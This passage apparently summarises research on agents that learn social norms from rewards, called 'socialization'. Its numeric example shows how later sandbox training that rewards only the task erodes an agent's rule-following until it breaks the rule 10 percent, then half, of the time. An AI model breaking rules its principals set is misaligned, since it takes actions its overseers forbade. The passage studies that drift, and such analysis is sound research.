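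They are more hopeful about agents that learn from experience which choice people reward in each situation. They call this process socialization, and show that with enough experience such an agent comes to match the rewards. Later training can also undo it. In a simple version, the agent starts as if it had seen each choice rewarded once, then sees the rule rewarded 98 times, so it chooses the task 1 percent of the time. Its maker then trains it in a sandbox that rewards only the task. After ten rounds, the agent would break the rule 10 percent of the time, and after 98 rounds, half the time. An agent that forgets older experience would change faster.
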